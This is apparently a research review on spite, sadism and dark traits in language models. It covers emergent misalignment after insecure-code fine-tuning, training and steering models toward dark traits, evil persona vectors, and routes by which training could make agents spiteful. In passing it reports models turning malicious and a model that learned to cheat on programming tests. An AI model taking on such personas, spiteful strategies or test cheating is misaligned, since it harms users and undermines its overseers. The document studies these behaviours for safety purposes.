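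After training on insecure code, *S* rose by an average of 70% in four models and *R* fell by 75%. An earlier version of the paper, which included DeepSeek-V3.1 among the four, reported a rise of 55% and a fall of 65%. Costa and Vicente later dropped that model from the main analysis because it began answering most ordinary questions with code after training on either secure or insecure code.

The fall in *R* is large, but *R* also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind, and only the rest can be related to misalignment.

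The rise in *S* is a surprising sign of collapse, because it means the characters' answers became *more* different. Costa and Vicente attribute it to cruder answers. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. If two characters' ratings of a statement change from 2 and 3 to 0 and 5, *S* rises from 0.5 to 2.5, even though the model portrays neither character any better.

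Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice had weaker effects than training on code. In two Qwen models, *S* rose by only 4% to 16%, and several increases were small relative to their margins of error. *R* fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice. The researchers used gentler training for these datasets, so the comparison with code isn't exact.

They also calculated the participation ratio of one Qwen model's activations as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. This ratio measures roughly how many independent ways the activations vary between characters, so shifting every character towards villainy by the same amount would not change it. After training on insecure code, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the final layer. But averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure-code and secure-code models differed by only about half a percentage point in how much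 the ratio changed. There was also only one training run for each kind of code, so these results provide modest support for a collapse.

Costa and Vicente also rely on a comparison with ordinary models playing toxic characters. Those models gave low ratings to care and fairness, while models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both highly. However, training on insecure code also produced one of the inverted personas that Weckauff and colleagues describe, in which a model does harm but calls itself aligned. Such a model would probably rate care and fairness highly too, so the ratings fit either reading.

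Costa and Vicente point out that the toxic persona feature could reflect a failure to maintain any coherent character rather than the adoption of a dark one. If the collapse reading is right, a common factor in models could be damage that increases several kinds of misbehaviour together, without any malicious disposition. A developer would then need to repair the model rather than remove a motive.

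Damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge after training on insecure code. In the EMERGE experiments, Qwen3 8B had the largest fall in coherent answers, 26.5 percentage points, but was only moderately misaligned. Wang and colleagues realigned their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. That seems like very few for rebuilding a damaged ability, but enough for switching the model back to a character it could still play.

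## What happens when single dark traits are trained or steered in a model

None of the training data discussed so far, from insecure code to bad legal advice, was about a single dark trait. Training a model on one trait and then measuring the others comes much closer to the experiment that nobody has run on people. Lulla and colleagues did this after their study of human participants, using questionnaires written for people as training data.

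### Training a model on one trait

The researchers fine-tuned seven models: four from OpenAI, two of Google's Gemini models and Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example paired a statement with the answer that scores highest on the trait, such as strong agreement with "It is wise to flatter important people". There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. Half of the dark answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half were "strongly disagree", so a model couldn't do well just by learning to agree. They trained each model on each trait separately, on all three together, and on the opposite answers for each of these four sets, which produced 56 fine-tuned models.

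They then gave each model the Short Dark Triad five times. This questionnaire is scored from 1 to 5, and none of its statements were in the training data. Before training, the models averaged 2.73 for Machiavellianism, 2.65 for narcissism and 2.16 for psychopathy. The table gives the average changes after training.

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
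| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

Training on any one trait raised all three by a lot. Machiavellian training even raised psychopathy more than psychopathic training did.

A single factor would explain most of this. Suppose training raises one factor, and each score responds to that factor with a fixed sensitivity:

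change in score = increase in the factor × sensitivity of that score

Every row of the table should then be a multiple of every other row. The psychopathy row is almost an exact multiple of the Machiavellianism row, with its three changes 0.83, 0.83 and 0.84 times the corresponding ones, so psychopathy training seems to have had the same effect, only weaker. It may have been weaker partly because the researchers had to leave out 20 of the psychopathy statements when training the OpenAI models, to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

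Narcissism fits a single-factor account less well. Narcissistic training raised Machiavellianism and psychopathy by about 0.72 times as much as Machiavellian training did. If a single factor explained all three traits, narcissism should have risen by 0.72 times the 0.95 it rose under Machiavellian training, or 0.68. It rose by 1.04, so about a third of the rise seems specific to narcissism. Similarly, in people, D accounted for less of narcissism than of psychopathy or Machiavellianism.

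The first two rows match almost perfectly, which is closer than the data can really support. There were only seven original models, and scores varied widely between runs. After psychopathic training, for example, the psychopathy score had a standard deviation of 1.27. The significance tests also counted every run as a separate observation, although runs of the same model are not independent.

Damage to the models from training could account for part of the rise in scores. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models overfitted to the short answers used in training and became worse at following instructions. A model that picked numbers at random would average 3 on every scale, a rise of 0.27 in Machiavellianism, 0.35 in narcissism and 0.84 in psychopathy. But all the averages after dark training were above 3, so random answers can't explain the whole rise.

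It is harder to rule out that the models were role-playing. The researchers added an instruction describing each model as "trained to simulate personality profiles", to discourage it from just repeating its training answers. A model that responds to this by playing a schemer will probably make the character callous too, because schemers in books usually are.

Models adjust their answers to what a situation seems to require. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) told seven models that they were being tested for various purposes, such as a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most models' dark triad scores fell when looking good would help them and rose when looking bad would. Machiavellianism and narcissism changed the most, while psychopathy changed less and not always in the expected direction. In the fine-tuned models psychopathy changed the most,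 so which trait changes most depends on how researchers bring about the change.

### Sadism, harm and lying after training

Lulla and colleagues also measured affective dissonance, the closest of their scales to sadism, and gave the models moral dilemmas and a game about lying. In some dilemmas, harming someone serves a greater good, while in others it brings too little benefit to be justified on any common moral view. In the game, a model could lie up to three times to gain at another player's expense. Sadistic answers score low on the original affective dissonance scale, so the table reverses it. The last row gives the expected scores for random answers.

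| Trained on | Affective dissonance (1–5) | Accepts unjustified harm | Accepts harm for a greater good | Lies (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.36 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.61 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Psychopathy | 3.11 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
| Narcissism | 2.83 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| (Random answers) | 3.00 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |

The Machiavellian training set is mostly about flattery, distrust, money and getting ahead, and contains nothing about enjoying other people's pain. Yet the models trained on it gave the most sadistic answers of all, ahead of models trained on psychopathy statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". This is the study's best evidence that training one dark trait into a model can also produce something like sadism.

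The averages for affective dissonance hide large differences between runs, though. The average of twelve random answers would usually be close to 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. After psychopathic training the standard deviation was 1.68, close to this scale's maximum of about 2. Some runs must have been extremely sadistic and others about as kind as before, so an average of 3.11 describes few of them. If the runs that became sadistic were also the ones that became Machiavellian, that would be much better evidence for a common factor than the averages are.

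The results on lying are weak. All three trained groups told about as many lies as a model tossing a coin would. The narcissistic models lied most, although they had changed least on the other measures in the table, and lying also predicted narcissism in the human study. But the largest difference between the groups is only 0.19 lies, with standard deviations of about 0.8.

### Training a model away from one trait

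Developers care more about the models trained on the opposite answers, which Lulla and colleagues call "light" models. These scored significantly lower than the original models on all three dark traits. They had the same amount of training in the same format as the dark models, so fine-tuning on questionnaires doesn't by itself increase dark traits.

The light models' average score probably fell by 0.62 points, rather than the 0.84 that the paper's figures imply. The paper compares their average of 1.89 over the three traits with an original average of 2.73, but 2.73 is the original score for Machiavellianism alone. The three original scores (2.73, 2.65 and 2.16) average 2.51. Because the 1.89 average combines all the light models, it doesn't show whether training away from one trait lowered the other two in the proportions that a single factor predicts.

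These models also had little malice to remove. A better test would be to take a model trained on all three dark traits and retrain it on the opposite answers for Machiavellianism only. If psychopathy and affective dissonance also fell, that would be evidence that the traits can be removed together, at least in the model's self-reports. The test would take little compute, because the retraining needs only 36 statements.

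### Steering with three features

Fine-tuning can change many things inside a model at once, so Berg and Lulla tried to change less by steering Llama 3.3 70B with individual features. They had the model comment on 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two. They chose three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they picked three other features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic", and also tried telling the model to be deeply Machiavellian.

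Besides giving the model the Short Dark Triad, they had it rate possible actions from 1 to 5 in 12 short scenarios they wrote about work and everyday life. They ran each test five times. Higher numbers mean darker responses in every column of the table.

| | Short Dark Triad | Scenarios | Callousness | Affective dissonance | Accepts unjustified harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 20% |
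| Three features added | 3.31 | 2.15 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 48% |
| Three features subtracted | 2.51 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 1.17 | 40% |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 46% |
| Told to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 4.42 | 40% |

Adding the three features made the model more exploitative and callous, but its ability to recognise emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Psychopathy rose by 1.35, Machiavellianism by 0.56 and narcissism by 0.36. In the fine-tuned models, by contrast, psychopathy and Machiavellianism had risen by similar amounts.

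Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for the scenarios, which would be extraordinarily large in a study of people, but the actual change was 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect size is so large because it divides this change by a standard deviation that reflects only how much one model's answers varied between runs, which was less than 0.1 points. In studies of people, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much people differ from one another.

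The paper's most interesting claim is that exploitation and deception are separate. With the features added, the model became much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work (both rose from 2 to 4). It remained completely unwilling to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a defect from a car buyer (both stayed at 1). The paper suggests that safety training has protected the model especially well against lying.

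There is little evidence for this. Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model recommends one of two options to a trusting player. Neither steering the model nor telling it to be Machiavellian ever changed its answers. When they swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended option B, so the game seems to have measured a bias toward option B rather than honesty.

The two scenarios about deception are more informative, because the model's scores on them can at least change. When told to be Machiavellian, the model averaged 4.83 over the 12 scenarios, or 58 points out of 60, so it must have scored at least 3 on each of these two. But some of the answers that steering did change also look like deception. The model became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited, and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Steering the features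 may have made the model more willing to keep quiet for its own benefit, but not to deceive in other ways.

### One feature at a time

Each feature alone had a small effect on the scenarios: 0.19 for manipulation, 0.34 for disregard of expectations and 0.32 for acting without consequences. Their combined effect was 0.77, less than the sum of 0.85, so the figures don't support Berg and Lulla's claim that the features did more together than the sum of their separate effects. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that in other models, steering two traits at once can work against both of them for some pairs.

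The features had different effects. The manipulation feature made the model more exploitative but no more aggressive or callous. It also led the model to accept smothering a baby to avoid capture. The feature for acting without consequences had the broadest effect, and was the only one that, on its own, made the model more willing to ignore bullying and to retaliate for an insult. Disregard for expectations did not lead the model to accept any new harm, but it removed the model's hesitation about harm it already accepted.

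If one factor controlled everything, the three features should have had similar effects of different sizes. They evidently didn't, but the details rest on very few answers. The rise in retaliation from 2.0 to 2.4, for example, is two extra points in total over five runs. The features also don't correspond to the individual dark traits that psychologists distinguish, so the experiment couldn't show whether someone could, say, remove psychopathy and leave narcissism.

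### Steering the other way

Subtracting the features is closer to what a developer would do. This barely changed the overall Short Dark Triad score, which went from 2.56 to 2.51. Machiavellianism fell from 3.00 to 2.64 and psychopathy from 1.65 to 1.43, but narcissism rose from about 3.03 to 3.47. The model also accepted unjustified harm in 40% of the dilemmas, twice as often as before. A developer who checked only the overall score or only psychopathy would have missed both increases.

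Subtraction may have worked badly because an ordinary model has little of these features, so subtracting a fixed amount easily overshoots. The results on the dilemmas fit this explanation. Adding the features, subtracting them, steering with other features found by label, and giving the model a dark instruction all at least doubled its acceptance of unjustified harm. Some of that increase may come from any disturbance to the model. Berg and Lulla did not test this by steering with random features.

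*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for ordinary personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness, overlapped. Making the directions perpendicular removed the overlap but made steering much less effective. If dark traits behave the same way, much of a direction's effect comes from the part it shares with other traits. A developer who subtracted only the part specific to one trait, to avoid side effects, would then lose much of that effect.

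The features found by label increased the Short Dark Triad score but had no effect on the scenarios. Berg and Lulla conclude that these features changed only how the model described itself. That goes too far, because the features also raised acceptance of harm about as much as the main three did. Still, the way researchers look for a direction clearly affects what they find. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used several methods to extract directions for evil and three other traits. All the methods produced directions that worked, but each brought out different aspects of each trait.

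### How traits can move together while behaviour separates

The fine-tuning experiment found that dark traits rose almost in lockstep, while the steering experiment found separable parts. These findings can be compatible, because traits that can be changed separately can also rise together. Fine-tuning can shift a whole character, with all the features that belong to it, while steering changes a few features and leaves the rest alone.

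The measurements differ too. The Short Dark Triad averages nine statements for each trait and, as with the D scales, averaging removes much of what is specific to each statement. If half of the variation in how far single answers shift were common to all nine, the common part would make up 90% of the variation in their average. Looking at single scenarios, as Berg and Lulla did, preserves more of the specific differences, but also more of the noise.

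Models' descriptions of themselves can also change without their behaviour changing. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-descriptions with behaviour in 12 models, using ordinary personality traits. Only about 24% of the relations between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of these went in the direction expected from studies of people, about what chance would give. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly affected how readily they gave in to a user's opinion.

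By this standard, the experiments on dark traits include very little behaviour. In the scenarios and dilemmas, the model reports what it would do by giving a number, often after being told that it is taking a personality questionnaire. Fine-tuning might make a model describe itself as thoroughly dark without making it much more harmful to its users.

### Judging what models write

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, avoided questionnaires. They raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, including narcissism, power-seeking and spitefulness but not sadism. They did this in four ways: with an instruction, with eight examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning. Another language model then rated the models' written answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. The researchers converted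 each rating *s* to log-odds, which spreads out differences near the ends of the scale:

log-odds = ln[(*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)]

shift = (average log-odds after − average log-odds before) / standard deviation of the log-odds

On average, the other traits shifted only about a quarter as much as the target trait. A low average is expected, because many of those traits, such as an interest in aesthetics, have nothing to do with malice. But the dark traits were not closely tied to one another either. Spitefulness changed by −0.05 after fine-tuning on narcissism and by +0.12 after fine-tuning on power-seeking. The researchers had predicted rises of 0.3 to 0.6, based on the correlations in people.

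A factor analysis of 19 of the traits produced three factors, which were very similar in all three models. One included narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and claims to be superintelligent. Another had spitefulness and punitiveness at one end and warmth and care for the user at the other. The third consisted of honesty, cooperation and respect for rules. If this is right, a developer who suppressed narcissism and power-seeking would have no particular reason to expect less spitefulness.

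The three factors are less firmly established than their similarity across models suggests. Hunter and colleagues removed the average effect of each method before the analysis and used a technique that keeps the factors uncorrelated. Both choices make a single general factor harder to detect. When they analysed only the fine-tuned models, they found support for just one or two factors. They had also discarded test questions whose answers revealed more than one unintended trait, whereas Moshagen and colleagues did roughly the reverse by choosing the statements that best measured D. Each team's selection favoured the kind of structure it found, and the true structure is probably somewhere in between.

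Much of the spillover also had little to do with the trained trait, because each model tended to change in its own characteristic way whatever it was trained on. This drift predicted how fine-tuning on one trait would change another with a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for predictions from human psychology. In one of the Qwen models, the drift led back towards its state before chat training, and the model showed less concern for the user and refused fewer harmful requests. Someone who trained that model on a dark trait might attribute a drop in its kindness to a dark factor, even though almost any fine-tuning would have caused it.

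Effects between traits often ran in only one direction. Training on spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training on narcissism or power-seeking hardly affected spitefulness. A single factor would not predict this asymmetry, but a network in which spite strengthens the other traits would. Removing spite might then weaken the other traits, while removing narcissism would leave spite in place.

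That inference assumes that lowering a trait has the opposite effect of raising it, which is often untrue. For example, training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. To find out what removing spite does, researchers would have to lower it in a spiteful model and measure its other traits.

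Training a model to be good is not a safe substitute. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised punitiveness by 0.62. Fine-tuning on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, raised spitefulness in all three models, by an average of 0.56. Fine-tuning on narcissism or power-seeking raised it far less.

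## Whether spite and sadism share one cause

None of these experiments measured spite and sadism separately in the same models. Of the two traits, Lulla and colleagues measured only something close to sadism, and Hunter and colleagues measured only spitefulness. To tell the two apart, researchers need a situation in which a spiteful agent and a sadistic one would act differently.

### A choice that separates the two motives

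Let *x* be what an agent gets for itself, *y* what another person gets, judged by that person's own preferences, and *s* how much that person suffers. In their simplest forms, the two motives are:

spiteful agent's score = *x* − *ay*

sadistic agent's score = *x* + *bs*

The weights *a* and *b* are positive, and each agent chooses the act with the highest score. A vengeful agent has a positive *a* only towards people it believes have wronged it.

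Suppose a rich man's assistant finds £100 in the man's old coat. The man has forgotten the money and will never miss it, though he would rather have it. The assistant could secretly burn it, with a risk of getting caught that is as bad for the assistant as losing £5. At the same risk, the assistant could hide the man's wallet for a day and then pretend to find it. The man would pay £20 to avoid that anxious day, during which he would suffer 50 units on some scale. Both weights are 0.5.

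| Act | Assistant's payoff | Owner's payoff | Owner's suffering | Spiteful score | Sadistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn the forgotten money | −5 | −100 | 0 | 45 | −5 |
| Hide the wallet for a day | −5 | −20 | 50 | 5 | 20 |

A spiteful assistant burns the money. A sadistic one has no reason to, because nobody suffers, and hides the wallet instead.

For an assistant with both motives, burning the money scores 45 and hiding the wallet scores 30, so it burns the money. Removing only the sadism doesn't change its choice, because burning the money still scores 45. Removing only the spite makes it hide the wallet instead, and someone who checked only for missing money would think the assistant had been cured.

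If the motives have a common cause, the weights can be written as:

*a* = *k*₁*g* + *e*₁

*b* = *k*₂*g* + *e*₂

Here *g* is a general disposition such as D, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are its effects on the two motives, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the influences specific to each motive. Reducing *g* to zero removes both motives only if *e*₁ and *e*₂ are close to zero.

### Spite and sadism in experiments on people

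Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people who admit to enjoying cruelty also behave cruelly. They asked 71 psychology students to choose between killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. About 27% chose to kill. These students dropped live pill bugs into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. With adjustments for gender, fear of bugs and the dark triad traits, each additional standard deviation of sadism was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing to kill. Without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs, the association was not statistically significant. Highly sadistic students who took part in the killing reported more pleasure afterwards than highly sadistic students who chose another task.

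In a second experiment, another 71 students could blast an opponent with loud noise, although the opponent never blasted them. When blasting took no extra work, sadism and psychopathy each predicted stronger blasts. Some students instead had to count letters in a nonsense text each time they wanted to use the noise. Sadism was the only dark trait that correlated significantly with doing this tedious work, at 0.40. But its contribution after accounting for the dark triad was not significant (*p* = 0.08), and the published statistics imply that this analysis included only 27 people. This is weak evidence for Buckels and colleagues' conclusion that only sadists will work for a chance to hurt an innocent person.

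Other psychologists would call the same behaviour spite. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) require a spiteful act to leave the actor worse off, partly to distinguish spite from sadism. Every statement on their 17-item scale involves such a loss, for example paying a fine, getting punched or living with an ugly front garden. They did not measure sadism, but among 556 students and 297 other adults, spitefulness correlated at 0.65 and 0.71 with the callous part of psychopathy, and only at 0.22 and 0.43 with its erratic, thrill-seeking part.

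One group of researchers treats giving something up to hurt someone as a sign of sadism, and the other treats it as part of the definition of spite. The sacrifice doesn't show which group is right, because it lowers *x* by the same amount in both formulas. It shows how much a person wants to do harm, but not whether they want the victim to suffer or only to end up with less.

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* reports eight studies with 2,255 participants, in which sadists enjoyed aggression only to the extent that they thought their target had suffered. The sadistic formula predicts this, and it also implies that sadists would get little pleasure from burning money its owner had forgotten. Sadism also predicted aggression even after accounting for the other dark traits the studies measured.

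The closest experiment on spite to burning the money is a bidding game in *Measuring the distribution of spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012). Players could, at no cost to themselves, raise the price that an unwitting rival paid. Most either never did so or did as much harm as they could, and roughly a quarter were consistently spiteful. The spiteful formula predicts this all-or-nothing pattern, because even a tiny positive *a* makes the greatest possible harm the best choice when harm is free. A model with only a trace of spite could therefore look very spiteful in a test where it gives up nothing by doing harm.

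Even when spite costs a person money, a small weight *a* on the other person's loss can be enough to motivate it. Marcus and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone proposed to keep 18 of 20 dollars and give the other player 2. If the other player refused, they got 1 dollar and the proposer got nothing. Refusing is the better choice if 1 > 2 − 18*a*, or *a* is above about 0.06. More than a third of players refused when they knew how much the proposer was keeping and believed that the proposer knew how little they would get for refusing. They refused less often without that knowledge, so this spite was probably in large part anger at an unfair offer rather than a general wish to harm.

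### What remains after removing the shared part

Spite's correlation with sadism is 0.59 and its correlation with psychopathy is 0.74. Suppose again that sadism and psychopathy correlate at 0.60. Among people who are equally psychopathic, the correlation between spite and sadism is then:

(0.59 − 0.74 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.27

On that assumption, overlap with psychopathy accounts for much of the correlation between spite and sadism. The remaining correlation would be 0.38 if sadism and psychopathy correlated at 0.50, and 0.15 if they correlated at 0.70.

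Spite seems to be distinctively tied to fairness and comparison with others. Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025), in *Spitefulness and envy*, link it to malicious envy through a self-centred view of fairness, in which people care much more about justice for themselves than for others. Martínez and Maner, in *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment*, found that spiteful people were more willing to pay to punish selfishness. By contrast, *Understanding the Dark Side of Costly Punishment* connects sadism with paying to punish people who *cooperate*. Spite may therefore be aimed more at people who seem to have too much or to have behaved badly, and sadism at anyone who can be made to suffer. Researchers could test this by giving the same people questionnaires on both traits and the chance to punish both selfish and cooperative people.

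Lasko (2021), in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, measured both spitefulness and sadism in 487 people. Lasko divided sadism into four factors, two of which covered verbal cruelty and enjoyment of watching violence. All four correlated moderately to strongly with spitefulness. Psychopathy was related to spitefulness only weakly or not at all, which contradicts both the correlation of 0.74 and the results of Marcus and colleagues. The results may differ because few of Lasko's participants admitted to any dark tendencies. They averaged 1.13 on one sadism factor, on a scale from 1 to 5, and correlations are unreliable when almost everyone gives the same answer.

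Psychologists also disagree about whether sadism is separate from psychopathy. Lasko concludes that it is, but the review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes a study in which a model with one factor for both traits fitted the data as well as a model with two factors. In Lasko's second study, 220 students could steal from an opponent in an online game, and none of the sadism factors predicted stealing overall. That would make sense if sadists need to see their victims suffer, but Lasko had predicted that sadists would be aggressive in the game.

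The human evidence therefore suggests that *e*₁ and *e*₂ are both above zero, though it doesn't show by how much. The evidence for a separate part is stronger for sadism, because several experiments adjusted for other dark traits.

### Four ways an AI could become spiteful

For AI systems, the cause of spite may matter more than its correlation with sadism. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. They wrote in 2023, before the discovery of emergent misalignment, and do not discuss removing a malicious persona. We can therefore only infer whether that would work, although some later experiments are relevant.

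Spite can be useful because it commits an agent to fighting. Suppose two agents want a resource worth 10, and a fight would leave each of them with −5. An ordinary agent that knows its opponent will fight gives way, because 0 is better than −5. A spiteful agent subtracts *a* times its opponent's payoff from its own, so giving way is worth −10*a* and fighting is worth −5 + 5*a*. It fights if *a* is above 1/3. Opponents who know this give way, and the spiteful agent gets 10 without a fight. Training that rewards winnings would favour such an agent, at least until it met a similar agent and they fought.

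Removing a villainous persona would probably not remove this kind of spite. The agent became spiteful because spite improved its results in the games, and a polite, businesslike negotiator can be just as committed to fighting as a villain. Further training in the same games would also tend to bring the spite back. Macé and colleagues suggest removing such games from the training instead. Spite helps the agent only if opponents can tell that it is spiteful, so agents are less likely to become spiteful this way when they know little about one another.

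Competition can also reward spite directly. Suppose an agent has 50 points and its rival has 54. The agent can earn 3 more and lose by 53 to 54, or give up 2 to reduce the rival's score by 10 and win by 48 to 44. If developers keep whichever agent comes first, they select the one that harmed its rival. If they judge each agent by its own points, 53 beats 48 and the agent has no incentive to harm its rival.

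This route leads to spite without sadism, because only the rival's score matters. Removing a persona that enjoys cruelty would leave the incentive in place. The nearest experimental evidence comes from OpenAI, which studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model's toxic persona feature became more active but did not cause all of its misbehaviour. Training for reward can apparently strengthen a malicious persona without all the resulting misbehaviour depending on it. But cheating on a test doesn't harm a rival, so this evidence is indirect.

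A model can also learn spite by imitating people, and this is the case where removing a persona is most likely to work. If the model learned spite from cruel characters, it probably learned sadism from them too, and suppressing those characters should reduce both. But a lot of human spite comes from ordinary people. Some retaliate when it does them no good, and negotiators often assume that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for their own. A model could learn this from respectable characters, and suppressing the cruel ones would leave it in place. Hunter and colleagues found that training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness more than training on narcissism did, which suggests that the danger is real. Macé and colleagues recommend filtering the training data and instructing the people who provide examples not to retaliate spitefully.

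The last route is failed generalisation, in which something a model learned in training causes harm in other situations. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that cooperate only because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects its severity. After release, one misunderstanding could trigger it.

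Emergent misalignment is a failure of generalisation, and ablating a shared direction often reduces it a lot. A dormant rule for punishment is harder to deal with because it might produce no malicious answers in ordinary tests, leaving researchers nothing from which to extract a direction. Ablating a malicious persona will not help either if the rule does not depend on one. Macé and colleagues propose searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour in them, which could work whatever mechanism produces the spite.

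Removing spite and sadism together therefore looks more plausible for a chat model that learned malice from text than for agents trained to beat one another. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model in the points game, rewarding some for their rank and others for their own points. They could then ablate the malicious persona in each copy and check whether the copy still gave up points to harm a rival who would never find out.

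### Sadism as part of an "evil" vector

A model's ability to portray evil forms very early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors at different stages in the training of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, and found a usable one after 0.22% of pretraining. They described a man called Alex as either evil or good, then had the model continue sentences about him, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". Vectors from early in pretraining could still make the finished chat model more evil, so its later safety training had not erased the direction.

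The researchers also divided evil into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four "roots": evil as a means to an end; threatened egotism, or attacking people after being challenged; idealism, in which moral views justify harm; and sadism, or harm for pleasure. Another language model sorted the evil passages they had used to compute the vectors. The share of sadistic passages grew early in pretraining, and it also grew in a second model, Apertus.

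The instructions may explain much of what looks here like a model acquiring sadism. In one description, the evil Alex's only goal is other people's suffering, and he finds satisfaction in it. As the model got better at following descriptions, its Alex would have become more sadistic even if the model's own tendencies had not changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts partly determine which kinds of evil appear.

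Their comparison of vectors extracted from descriptions, dialogues and stories is more informative about whether evil is a single thing. In OLMo-3, steering with the dialogue vector produced very little sadism and more idealism, while the description vector produced more threatened egotism, the root closest to vengeful spite. In Apertus, however, the dialogue vector made sadism more prominent, so no method consistently isolates it.

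All the cosine similarities between the three vectors were below 0.5, so ablating one would remove less than 25% (0.5²) of an activation along another. A developer who removed evil as found in dialogues could therefore leave much of the evil found in descriptions. This is a prediction, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the vectors but did not remove them.

### Answers that declare pleasure in suffering

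Fine-tuned models sometimes describe sadism as their own motive. One referee of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues, pointed out in the peer review file that most research on AI risk is about systems that harm people as a means to another end, such as their own survival. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers instead presented harm as an end in itself, "declaring pleasure in human suffering". The referee considered this especially important and complained that the paper did not distinguish between the two kinds of harm.

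Betley and colleagues agreed that it was interesting and wrote of plenty of evidence of misaligned behaviour for its own sake, but they declined to attribute goals to the models. In one of their experiments, models behaved much the same whether they were told they would gain or lose points, which is not how something pursuing a goal usually behaves. Another referee thought that even talk of misaligned personas went too far, because only a minority of the answers were malicious.

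A model's statement that it enjoys suffering may not show sadism, since the model could be producing what a villain would say. Indifference to points doesn't rule out sadism, because a sadist may care little about its own payoff. Better evidence would be a model that kept choosing acts with more suffering when the points it gave up, the wording and the victim's losses were all the same.

### What the tests of removal measured

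The experiments that removed something from a model mostly reported broad measures of harm. Most experiments that measured spite or sadism by name tried to increase that trait.

| Experiment | What the researchers did | Relevant result they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Ablated a misaligned direction | Overall rate of misaligned answers |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Ablated a misaligned direction | Overall rate of misaligned answers |
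| Nadaf | Ablated a reckless-speaker subspace | Overall rate of misaligned answers |
| Perin and colleagues | Edited the weights using an evil vector | Evil score |
| Berg and Lulla | Added or subtracted three features | Affective dissonance, which is close to sadism |
| Hunter and colleagues | Raised single traits | Spitefulness |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Added evil vectors | Share of evil answers that were sadistic |

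Only Berg and Lulla tried to lower something, which they did by subtraction, and also measured a trait close to sadism. But the unsteered model had almost no sadism to remove, and they did not measure spite separately.

A low overall rate of misaligned answers puts an upper limit on both openly spiteful and openly sadistic ones. When Soligo and colleagues reduced misaligned answers to 0.25%, neither kind could have exceeded that rate on the questions they used. But Betley and colleagues note that several follow-up studies, including those by Wang and by Soligo, reuse the general questions from Betley's study, which ask for things like a wish or a quick way to make money. These questions give a model many chances to express malice, but they don't test whether it would destroy money that its owner would never miss.
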